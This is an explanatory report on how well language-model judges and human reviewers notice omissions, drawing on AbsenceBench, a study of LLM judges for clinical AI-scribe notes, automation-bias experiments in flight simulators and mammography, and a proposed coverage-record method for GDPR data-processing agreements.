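The simplest test lets the model compare an incomplete document with the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and software changes, and the two versions together averaged 5,000 tokens. The table shows some of the models' F1 scores.

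| Model | Poems | Numbers | Software changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |

When the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software changes.

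Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble noticing a deleted line because, unlike an inserted line, it has no tokens that can receive attention. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

This result fits the attention explanation but doesn't prove it. The markers also show how many lines are missing and where, so the model only has to look up what the original has at each place. A compliance reviewer can't use this fix, because anyone who could place the markers would already know where the gaps are.

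Another possible cause of the low scores on software changes is commission error, in which the model lists lines that were not missing. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran the test with the original prompt and a more general one, and obtained F1 scores of 44.7% and 23.4% on software changes. On average, the answers listed 13.1 and 26.1 lines, respectively, although only 3.8 were missing. If the scores pool all the lines, these averages imply that the answers included over 90% of the missing lines with either prompt, and that most of the lost points came from the extra lines.

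These results are from older models, and the leaderboard on the project page for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still has Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on documents that included contracts from CUAD. It reports that the models are still far from the maximum score on deletions. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 on the contracts, but in most conditions it did not help Gemini.

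Tong and colleagues also added stray spaces inside words, an error that scanning software often makes. In contracts, deletions were harder to find when the text had a moderate number of stray spaces than when it had a space between every pair of letters. A company that reviews scanned contracts should therefore check the quality of the extracted text first.

Fu and colleagues note that a simple program could solve their task perfectly. So if a company wants to know what a supplier deleted from its standard contract, it should use ordinary document-comparison software. But most compliance reviews have no complete original to compare against, so the reviewer has to work out what should be there.

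### Clinical notes with one known error

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had no complete original to compare with. It studied AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. Developers often have a model judge read the transcript and the note and flag problems. A second model that checks a compliance report against the file has a similar job.

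The researchers first considered using clinicians' notes from two public collections as the answer key. They had a model compare 98 of these notes with the transcripts, and it found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies in the first collection. The model applied a strict standard, and the notes in that collection are brief by design, so some gaps may be reasonable summarising. Still, the notes were too incomplete to serve as an answer key.

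Fox and colleagues therefore built their key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript, other models checked the list, and the researchers used the checked list to repair the note. To test this method, they compared its lists for 27 consultations with lists written by people, and found that it had recovered 646 of 650 facts.

They then made 500 pairs of notes, each with a repaired note and a copy containing one known error, and used 495 pairs for the main evaluation. The copy lacked a fact in 293 of these pairs and contained added or altered content in the other 202. Removing every trace of a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed the researchers' checks.

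### How well the judges separated the notes

The main measure is *paired discrimination*, which shows how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its correct version:

paired discrimination = (share of pairs where the flawed note scores lower) + ½ × (share of tied pairs)

A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. One design rated the note with a missing fact lower than the complete note in 27% of the omission pairs and rated the two notes the same in 63%. Counting each tie as half, it scored 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585.

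Fox and colleagues made eight judge designs by combining three two-way choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note was complete. It answered either yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once, or eight times with the answers averaged. All eight designs used GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

In live use, the judge has no correct version to compare a note with, so the table also shows how often each design flagged incomplete notes and how often it flagged complete ones.

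| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
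| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design did well on added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) and poorly on omissions (0.50 to 0.63). None could reliably pick out incomplete notes without also flagging many complete ones.

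### Why rewording, voting and optimisation did not help

A judge can flag more incomplete notes simply by flagging more notes of every kind. When the single yes-or-no judge also had to check completeness, the share of notes it flagged rose from 9.6% to 40.3% for incomplete notes and from 8.9% to 31.8% for complete ones. A flag was therefore still weak evidence that a note was incomplete. A developer who tested the judge only on incomplete notes would miss this and conclude that it had become four times as good.

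Asking the judge eight times and taking a vote brought the smallest and least reliable improvement. Voting can remove random variation between answers, but it can't help much if the judge usually fails to detect a difference between the two notes.

Fox and colleagues also varied the prompt of a judge that their company uses in production, which included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered detection of incomplete notes from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. This was the only wording change that improved detection without increasing false alarms, but paired discrimination was still only 0.556.

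The researchers then used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, has a model study the prompt's mistakes, and rewrites the prompt. The winning prompt from the first search flagged 23.0% of incomplete notes and 21.9% of complete ones. A later search tried to improve the strongest of the eight designs, but raised its paired discrimination by only 0.004 on notes not used in the search.

These searches were seriously limited because every prompt ran without reasoning and with at most 1,024 output tokens. The first winning prompt told the judge to list the important facts in the transcript and check the note for each one, but the judge had little room to do so.

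Fox and colleagues think judges miss omissions because "is anything missing?" is too open a question. A judge can compare a wrong dose in the note with the transcript, but the question doesn't direct it to an allergy that the note omits. Chen and colleagues' models had similar trouble recovering words that the researchers had removed from finished lists.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

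Detection improved when Fox and colleagues replaced the open question with closed checks. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes weak or repeated facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
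4. A model looks again for the facts marked absent, and must quote the note to show that one is there.
5. The program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

Instead of asking whether the note is complete, the pipeline asks, for example, whether it records the patient's allergy to clindamycin.

The last step matters because a single missing fact barely changes an average. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and incomplete ones 92.9%. The gap is small partly because even good notes leave out some minor facts. In a smaller test, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of incomplete notes and the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%, both with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

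Fox and colleagues also reran the first prompt that GEPA had produced, with high reasoning and more output tokens. This let the judge list and check the facts in a single call. They flagged a note if at least two of three runs scored it below 10.

| | Pipeline | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete notes flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
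| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Information in the flag | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |
| Cost | $0.45 per note | $0.046 per call |

The optimised prompt finds more and costs less, even with three calls per note. But its flag leaves the reader to recheck the whole transcript, while the pipeline's flag identifies the fact to check. The pipeline is also weak at detecting added content, since a note can contain every listed fact and some invented ones too, so it needs a separate check for these commission errors.

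Both methods missed most omissions. If 20 of every 100 notes lack a fact, then at these rates about 16% of the notes that the pipeline didn't flag would still lack one, as would about 14% of those that the optimised prompt didn't flag. A note that passes is therefore only slightly more likely to be complete than an unchecked one.

### Does the list help, or the closed checks?

Fox and colleagues separated the two effects on 151 pairs they had kept out of the prompt searches. The table shows paired discrimination for omissions.

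| Method | Without reasoning | With high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with an open question | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same judge, given the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written prompt about omissions | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Optimised prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| A closed check of each fact | 0.786 | Not run |

Giving the judge the list accounted for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786. The rest came from requiring a separate answer for each fact. So a compliance team that pastes a checklist into a prompt and asks for an overall opinion may lose much of the benefit.

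Reasoning improved detection of missing content with the open question but not with the hand-written prompt. It also improved detection of added and altered content, so the gap between detecting wrong text and detecting missing text did not shrink. Several of these figures come from a single run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

The pipeline may have an advantage because it resembles the method that produced the answer key, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. But another fact-checking method, with its own prompts and list, scored 0.801 on the same pairs, which suggests that the benefit isn't specific to the pipeline. That method checked about 62 facts per consultation and, under its normal rule, flagged 98.7% of complete notes because no real note contained everything on its list. Such a list therefore has to leave out facts that a good note can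 omit.

A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, without knowing which judge had given which answer, and sided with the pipeline every time. The physician was one of the researchers, so this is weaker evidence than an outside review would be.

### A different model as judge

The researchers repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The better one scored 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.683 on omissions, so the gap between the two remained. But when asked a single open question, Gemini flagged 19.9% of incomplete notes and only 2.1% of complete ones, a result that no GPT-5.4 design came close to.

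The pipeline also helped Gemini less. On the smaller set of notes, Gemini caught 22.1% of the omissions with the pipeline and 16.5% when it was asked an open question, at the same false-alarm rate. Gemini can't run with reasoning turned off, so the smaller gain may be due to the model, to reasoning, or to both. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and the newest models may need less help from a pipeline.

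### When the fact survives elsewhere

In 57 of the incomplete notes, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these notes. The optimised prompt flagged four, or 7.0%, about the same as its false-alarm rate on complete notes.

The surviving statement in such a note was usually under a different heading, where a reader who consults only the expected section would miss it. A judge that accepts the note because the information is still there would overlook this problem. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately.

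Where a statement appears could matter even more in a contract. Suppose the introduction mentions a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches, but the clause on the supplier's duties doesn't. A check for the deadline anywhere in the contract would pass, although the introduction may not bind the supplier. It would be better to check whether a binding clause sets the deadline.

### Results on real notes

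Fox and colleagues also tried their methods on 261 notes from *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial scribes. That study had verified an omission in 87 of the notes. With the same flagging rules as before, the pipeline caught 51.7% of these 87, but it also flagged 22.4% of the notes in which the companion study had verified no problem. The optimised prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%, respectively. Some of the flags on notes with no verified problem may have been correct, because the companion study could have missed omissions.

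After the researchers adjusted its threshold to the real notes, the prompt caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight original designs caught 29.9% at 9.8%, so the prompt's advantage was mainly fewer false alarms. A company that adopts either method would have to set the threshold on documents of its own that people have already checked carefully.

The researchers work for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline they recommend, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary judges fail and that a more elaborate product helps. But they report poor results for their own production judge, and they have released the test pairs, prompts and judgements so that others can check the work. Independent replication on real notes would still be valuable.

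### From clinical transcripts to compliance files

The method should transfer best to finding provisions that are missing from a document. Much of the list can come from the standard, as it came from the transcript in the clinical test. For example, a requirement to report breaches within 72 hours becomes the question "does a binding clause require the supplier to report breaches within 72 hours?"

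But a model can't get the whole list from the standard alone, because some requirements apply only in certain circumstances. If an annex shows that the supplier stores personal data abroad, the rules on international transfers may apply, and the model has to read the annex before it can add that check. The recovery of 646 of 650 clinical facts doesn't show that a model could list the duties in a statute equally well, since exceptions and cross-references affect which duties apply.

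The team would also need its own definition of a critical requirement. When Fox and colleagues let the pipeline flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of incomplete notes but also flagged 35.7% of complete ones. Two models that graded which clinical facts were critical without written guidance agreed only slightly more often than chance, while two that followed a written guide agreed much more often.

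Noticing that another model's report omits a finding is harder than noticing that a fact from a transcript is missing, because the file often doesn't state the breach directly. For example, a staff list may show that an engineer left on 3 March, while an access log shows that the engineer's account was active on 20 March. The model checking the report must compare the two records and apply the access rule before it can look for the finding in the report.

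A partial solution is to list the comparisons the report should cover instead of the findings it should contain. If 60 people have left the company, the checking model can search the report 60 times, once for the status of each person's account. This identifies anyone the report doesn't cover, but someone still has to check the access log to know whether the stated statuses are correct.

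## Do human reviewers notice what the model left out?

People who work with an automated aid often find more problems than people who work alone, but they tend to overlook more of the problems the aid did not flag. The best evidence comes from studies of flight simulators and breast screening. Recent studies of professionals using language models mostly measure whether people accept wrong answers, and few show how often people notice what is missing.

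### Two forms of automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, describes two forms. A person may follow a wrong prompt despite contradictory information, which psychologists call a commission error, or fail to act because no prompt came, which they call an omission error. Both terms refer to the person's behavior rather than the model's output.

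If a model wrongly reports that clause 9 breaks a rule, and a lawyer rewrites the clause without checking the rule, the lawyer has acted on a false warning. A lawyer can also fail to act because the model gave no warning, for example by signing a contract that lacks a breach-notification clause when they would normally have noticed the gap.

A reviewer can miss the same clause for two other reasons:

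- *Reduced vigilance after long reliable use*, often called complacency, builds up with experience. A reviewer who found nothing wrong with the last 50 lists may stop opening the files. Automation bias can appear the first time someone uses a tool.
- *Rare targets* are easy to miss even without an aid, because people who seldom find what they are looking for tend to search less thoroughly. In breast screening, fewer than 1% of cases are cancers. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* cites estimates that 16% to 27% of cancers discovered between screenings had left visible signs on earlier films. Fatigue and the difficulty of the images also contribute to these misses, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of rarity.

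A better model could make both of these problems worse, because it would leave the reader fewer issues to find and less practice at finding them.

### The flight-simulator experiment

To isolate automation bias, researchers have to give the same problems to people with and without an automated aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did this with 80 students in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999).

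Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that the map and gauges were always right.

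Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, said nothing about six and gave wrong advice on six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses among the 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
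| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3%, although both groups had the same gauges and map on their screens. The report's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, but its averages imply 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpit design.

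On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to miss more events. This suggests that people can stop monitoring because they see it as the aid's job, even if they know the aid is imperfect.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to document review. The students were busy with the joystick, and a gauge left its red zone after ten seconds whether or not they had noticed it. A lawyer can reread a contract, but has much more to read than four small panels on a screen, so checking for what the aid missed takes far more effort.

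### Cancers that the software did not mark

For decades, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays. These marks are like a language model's list of compliance findings, and a cancer the software doesn't mark is like a finding the model silently omits.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had 20 specialists examine 60 sets of mammograms, half from patients with cancer, alongside the software's output. The researchers had chosen the cases so that this output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 specialists later examined the same mammograms without the software.

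The group with the software found a smaller share of the cancers on average. The difference was greatest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The two groups were made up of different people, so some of the gap could reflect differences in skill. The software also failed far more often than it would in ordinary screening, so the overall drop in detection is weak evidence of how useful it normally is.

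*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* found the opposite overall result, even though its software also failed to mark about half of the cancers (15 of 31). The study used 120 cases, including the 31 cancers, all of which an earlier screening had missed. Nineteen radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the software and 42.1% with it. They also recalled more healthy patients for further tests with the software (23.9%) than without it (16.9%). The totals don't separate marked from unmarked cancers, so the software may have led radiologists to miss more of the unmarked ones while finding more of the marked ones.

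Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions, but only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. However, these radiologists saw a wrong suggestion, and experience might help more or less when the AI suggests nothing.

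### Professionals working with language models

The recent studies of language models mostly test whether a model's answer to a set question changes a professional's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians. Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions, saw the answers and sources from an assistant called CORA, and could then change their own answers.

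With CORA's help, the physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians thought a source supported CORA in 23 of these cases, and they gave up their correct answer in 15 of them. They did so in only 2 of the other 25.

The physicians looked at the evidence and usually resisted advice that lacked support. But a missing finding comes with no source to check, so a reader can't find it this way. The questions were also closed, and every physician knew what to consider.

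Other trials have had mixed results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues found no significant improvement in physicians' diagnostic reasoning when they could use GPT-4. In a later trial on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. These trials measured the quality of answers about a given patient, which is a different task from finding every problem in a file.

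### Do people find omissions especially hard?

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues comes closer to measuring missed issues. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four:

- A misspelt medication name.
- Outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
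- No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- A reply that treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Twenty physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages, of which 14 were sound and four contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* gives the average miss rate as two-thirds. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance. Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

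As Fox and colleagues summarise the results, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the other errors. Fox and colleagues found that their own model judges were much worse at detecting omissions than wrong text, so they suggest that this gap may be characteristic of models rather than of reviewing in general.

That is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it. The first two errors on the list are wrong text and the other two are mainly missing warnings, so there are only two examples and 40 decisions for each kind. A difference of ten percentage points would be only four decisions. The two kinds also overlap, because the reply about the child both lacked a warning and contained a wrong explanation. Unlike a silent omission, that explanation gave the physicians something to object to.

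The study also had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies. It shows that physicians often fail to correct a faulty draft, but not how many of the same errors, such as missing urgent signs, they would have made without one.

Fox and colleagues collected other figures on how well people detect omissions. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who could read the source document found 50.4% of the omissions, a figure that Fox and colleagues consider optimistic. In a study by Shen and colleagues, 12 radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports, averaging 61.8%. Those omissions were easier to notice because readers could tell from the remaining text that something was missing.

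The tasks differ too much for these figures to give a general rate. The figures do show that people miss many omissions, even in short medical documents on subjects they know well. The evidence that omissions are harder to catch than other errors is much weaker for people than for models.

### Stein's argument about nuclear safety reviews

Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research organisation, applies this research to regulators in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026). Stein argues that reviewers of nuclear safety documents may treat the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong.

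The tool's recall determines how much reviewers can infer from an unflagged section. Suppose a section has a 20% chance of containing an issue before anyone reviews it, and the model never raises false alarms. If the model finds 70% of issues, the chance that an unflagged section contains one is 7%. With 95% recall, it is about 1%. The lack of a flag from a good tool is therefore some evidence that a section has no issues, but it isn't proof, and reviewers can't tell how much weight to give it without knowing the tool's recall.

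Stein acknowledges that a regulator's review has some protection against missed omissions. It can last months, several people usually look at the same material, and reviewers must justify their conclusions in writing. But a long review also gives them time to get used to a tool that is nearly always right. They may stop sampling the underlying documents, lose the skill of reviewing without AI, or assume that a colleague has done the checking. Stein suggests that an aid with 95% accuracy might cause its most serious failures only after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

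Stein's paper makes an argument and presents no new data. Stein describes its contribution as anticipatory, since regulators do not yet use AI widely enough to provide much direct evidence. Much of the evidence the paper cites is about people following wrong output. For example, in a study of clinicians in 13 American states, a deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and by 9.1 points when it explained its answers. The explanations therefore helped little, but these clinicians had a wrong answer to respond to, and Stein is mainly worried about readers who see nothing that would prompt them to notice an omission.

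The claim about teams has more direct support. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had not flagged. If the same is true of regulators, adding a second reviewer would not help much unless that person searched the documents separately.

### How an aided team can find more and still miss more

People also miss a great deal without an aid, so a decline in vigilance doesn't necessarily make the whole review worse. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of image-analysis software, pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of 5,264 aided observations and became less accurate in 0.6%. But the software was wrong in only 2.3% of the observations, so the pathologists had few chances to follow a mistake.

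Language models miss a larger share of the issues in long contracts than in short ones, which changes the balance between what a reviewer gains from the model's list and what the reviewer stops finding. Suppose a file has 40 issues, of which a model reports 28 and omits 12. A reviewer working alone who finds half of each group finds 14 of the reported issues and 6 of the omitted ones, or 20 in total. With the model's list, the same reviewer accepts all 28 reported issues but searches less and finds only 2 of the omitted ones, or 30 in total.

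| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with the list | Full reading first, then the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 28 issues that the model found | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| The 12 issues that the model missed | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| All 40 issues | 20 (50%) | 30 (75%) | 34 (85%) |

The list raises total recall from 50% to 75%, but recall on the issues the model missed falls from 50% to 17%. A manager would be right to keep the tool based on the totals, but could also recover four more issues by having the reviewer search as thoroughly as they would without the list.

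In general, the share of issues that the aided reviewer finds is:

total recall = m × a + (1 − m) × b

- m is the model's recall.
- a is the share of the model's real findings that the reviewer accepts.
- b is the share of the model's missed issues that the reviewer finds.

If the model lists 70% of the real issues and the reviewer confirms all of those but finds only 17% of the rest, together they find 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.17, or about 75%. If the model's recall were 40%, it would list 16 of the 40 real issues and the reviewer would find 4 of the other 24. The total would be 20, the same as without the model, and if the model's recall were any lower, the reviewer would do better alone.

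The example assumes the reviewer is equally good at finding both kinds of issue. But issues that a model misses may also be hard for people to find, so the reviewer might have found only 3 of the 12 alone and would lose only one by relying on the list. The totals also ignore severity, so ten extra minor issues may not make up for the four lost issues.

Performance in the flight simulator was likewise better overall but worse on the unannounced events. A company that tests its reviewers should therefore use an answer key and report both the share of all issues they found and the share they found of those the model missed.

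### Does it help to read the file first?

Reading the file before seeing the model's list should protect the reviewer's own findings, because the list can't yet limit the search. According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists who use breast-screening software to interpret the images before they see the software's marks. They must also not dismiss a finding just because the software did not mark it.

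The same review describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which the radiologist detected 41 of 49 lesions and the software detected 40. Using the software increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%, which matches the increase from 41 to 49. If the 49 are all the lesions that either of them found, the software added 8 and the radiologist found 9 that the software missed. A radiologist who looked only at the software's marks would have missed those 9.

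The study did not compare reading first with seeing the marks first, so it doesn't prove that reading first is better. The radiologists also rejected 97.4% of the marks, so they had little reason to rely on them. Reviewers would probably be more tempted to trust a language model's list, in which most findings may be correct.

*AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians either received the AI's opinion first or used it as a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources. The trial measured diagnostic performance, so it doesn't show which order is better for noticing omissions.

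Reading first also removes much of the benefit of these tools, which companies use largely to avoid a full reading. Stein recommends it only for the conclusions that matter most for safety. But a team that chooses what to read independently by looking at the model's most serious findings will never choose a subject the model omitted. To catch omissions, the team would need to choose topics in advance, for example by having a person read every provision on emergency cooling before seeing any AI output.

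### Warnings, training and accountability

Warnings do little to help people notice what an aid missed. All the aided students in the flight-simulator experiment knew that the aid could miss events. Skitka tested stronger measures in a follow-up with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's advice, others that they must, and a third group also learned about both forms of automation bias. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation.

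None of these measures significantly changed how many unannounced events students missed, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. Teaching them about automation bias did reduce the number of wrong recommendations they followed, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6. The experiment had only 96 crews spread over many combinations of conditions, so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

The "Verify" label failed because it appeared only with a recommendation, so when the aid missed an event, there was no label either. A compliance tool that puts "please check this finding" beside each item has the same weakness.

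Practice may improve a person's own searching more than their use of the aid. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, readers looked for small growths in the lungs over several sessions. Without software, their sensitivity rose from 65% in the earlier sessions to 70% in the later ones, though they also raised more false alarms. When they could use the software to add to their own findings, sensitivity rose from 69% to 71%. The improvement from using the software was not statistically significant in either the earlier or later sessions.

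Stein reports that aviation training works better when the automation is made to fail during practice than when instructors only warn that it might, although some bias remains. A compliance team could similarly remove real findings from a model's list and ask reviewers to complete it. This would give reviewers practice at finding omissions, but its effect on real reviews is unknown.

Holding people accountable for the result has also had mixed effects. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but the researchers found this link afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Pilots also tended to "remember"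 cues that had never appeared, so a reviewer's sincere statement that they checked everything is weak evidence that they did.

### Would it help to show the tool's miss rate?

A company could put a notice above each list, such as "in our tests, this tool missed 3 out of 10 issues". Such a notice seems sensible, but there is little sign that anyone has tested whether it helps readers find more of the missing issues. In some of Skitka's later experiments, people received exact reliability figures for an automated system and for other instruments, but they had to choose between sources that disagreed rather than search for something no source had reported.

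The first flight-simulator experiment gives some reason for doubt. The students thought the aid failed to announce about 19% of events, more than three times the true rate, yet they still missed many of the events it left out. Knowing the miss rate might help a manager decide how much independent reading to pay for, but it doesn't tell the reviewer where to look. A coverage record would at least show which requirements and passages the model had checked.

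## Which ways of working make omissions visible?

A list of findings leaves out any issue the model overlooked, but a *coverage record* still has an entry for it because every requirement or passage gets its own row, including those where the model found nothing wrong. For example, the requirements for a data-processing agreement, the contract under which one company handles personal data for another, are in Article 28(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), known as the GDPR.

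### Building a coverage record

1. Split the standard into separate requirements. Perkins Coie's *GDPR Article 28 Checklist* (2018) does this in a table with columns for the requirement, compliance and the citation. It has separate rows for following the client's documented instructions and for international transfers, which the GDPR puts in one point. In a shared row, a good clause on instructions could hide a bad one on transfers.
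2. Turn each requirement into a closed check, such as "does a binding clause require the supplier to delete or return the data when the service ends?"
3. Ask the model each question separately, since Fox and colleagues found that this exposed more omissions than one open question. Require one of four results (met, not met, not applicable or not determined) and the passage relied on. If the model finds no passage, it must list the sections it searched.
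4. Have the software log which pages it gave the model. The model's own statement that it read everything is not a substitute.
5. Run an ordinary program over the table to find rows without a result, quotations that do not appear in the contract and pages that never reached the model.
6. Have a person settle the open rows and check the others as far as time allows.

This is part of the record for an invented agreement between a payroll supplier and its client:

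| Requirement | GDPR article | Result | Passage relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow only documented instructions | 28(3)(a) | Met | Clause 3.1 |
| Transfer data abroad only on instructions | 28(3)(a) | Not met | Clause 3.4 lets the supplier choose the country |
| Take the required security measures | 28(3)(c) | Not determined | Clause 5 refers to Annex 2, which the software could not read |
| Put the same duties on subcontractors | 28(3)(d) | Not applicable | Clause 6.1 forbids subcontracting |
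| Help the client answer people's requests about their data | 28(3)(e) | Not met | Nothing found in clauses 1–16 or Annexes 1 and 3 |
| Delete or return the data at the end | 28(3)(g) | Met | Clause 11.2 requires deletion within 30 days |
| Allow audits | 28(3)(h) | | |

An ordinary list might contain only the two "not met" findings. The record also shows which annex was unreadable and has an empty row for audits, which a program can detect without understanding the contract. If Annex 3 names a hosting subcontractor, anyone who knows this can dispute the "not applicable" row, because the omission is now a specific statement that can be checked, much like a commission error.

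*NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR* (2022) tested a similar method before chatbots became common. Researchers worked with legal experts to write the GDPR's requirements as separate "shall" statements, then used software to check 30 real agreements against them. Precision was 89.1% and recall was 82.4%. Current models may do better, but this software missed almost a fifth of the violations even with a list of what to look for.

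### What the record can still hide

If nobody puts a requirement on the list, the table has no row for it. For example, a team that used only points (a) to (h) of Article 28(3) would miss the sentence after them, which requires the supplier to tell the client immediately if it believes an instruction breaks data-protection law. The team can catch such gaps by numbering every sentence of the article and linking each one to a row or marking it as creating no requirement. This wouldn't catch a missing requirement from another source, such as the client's own policy on where to store data.

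Lists also go out of date. Perkins Coie's checklist dates from March 2018, more than three years before the European Data Protection Board adopted its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), which it corrected in 2022. The record should therefore give the version and date of every standard applied.

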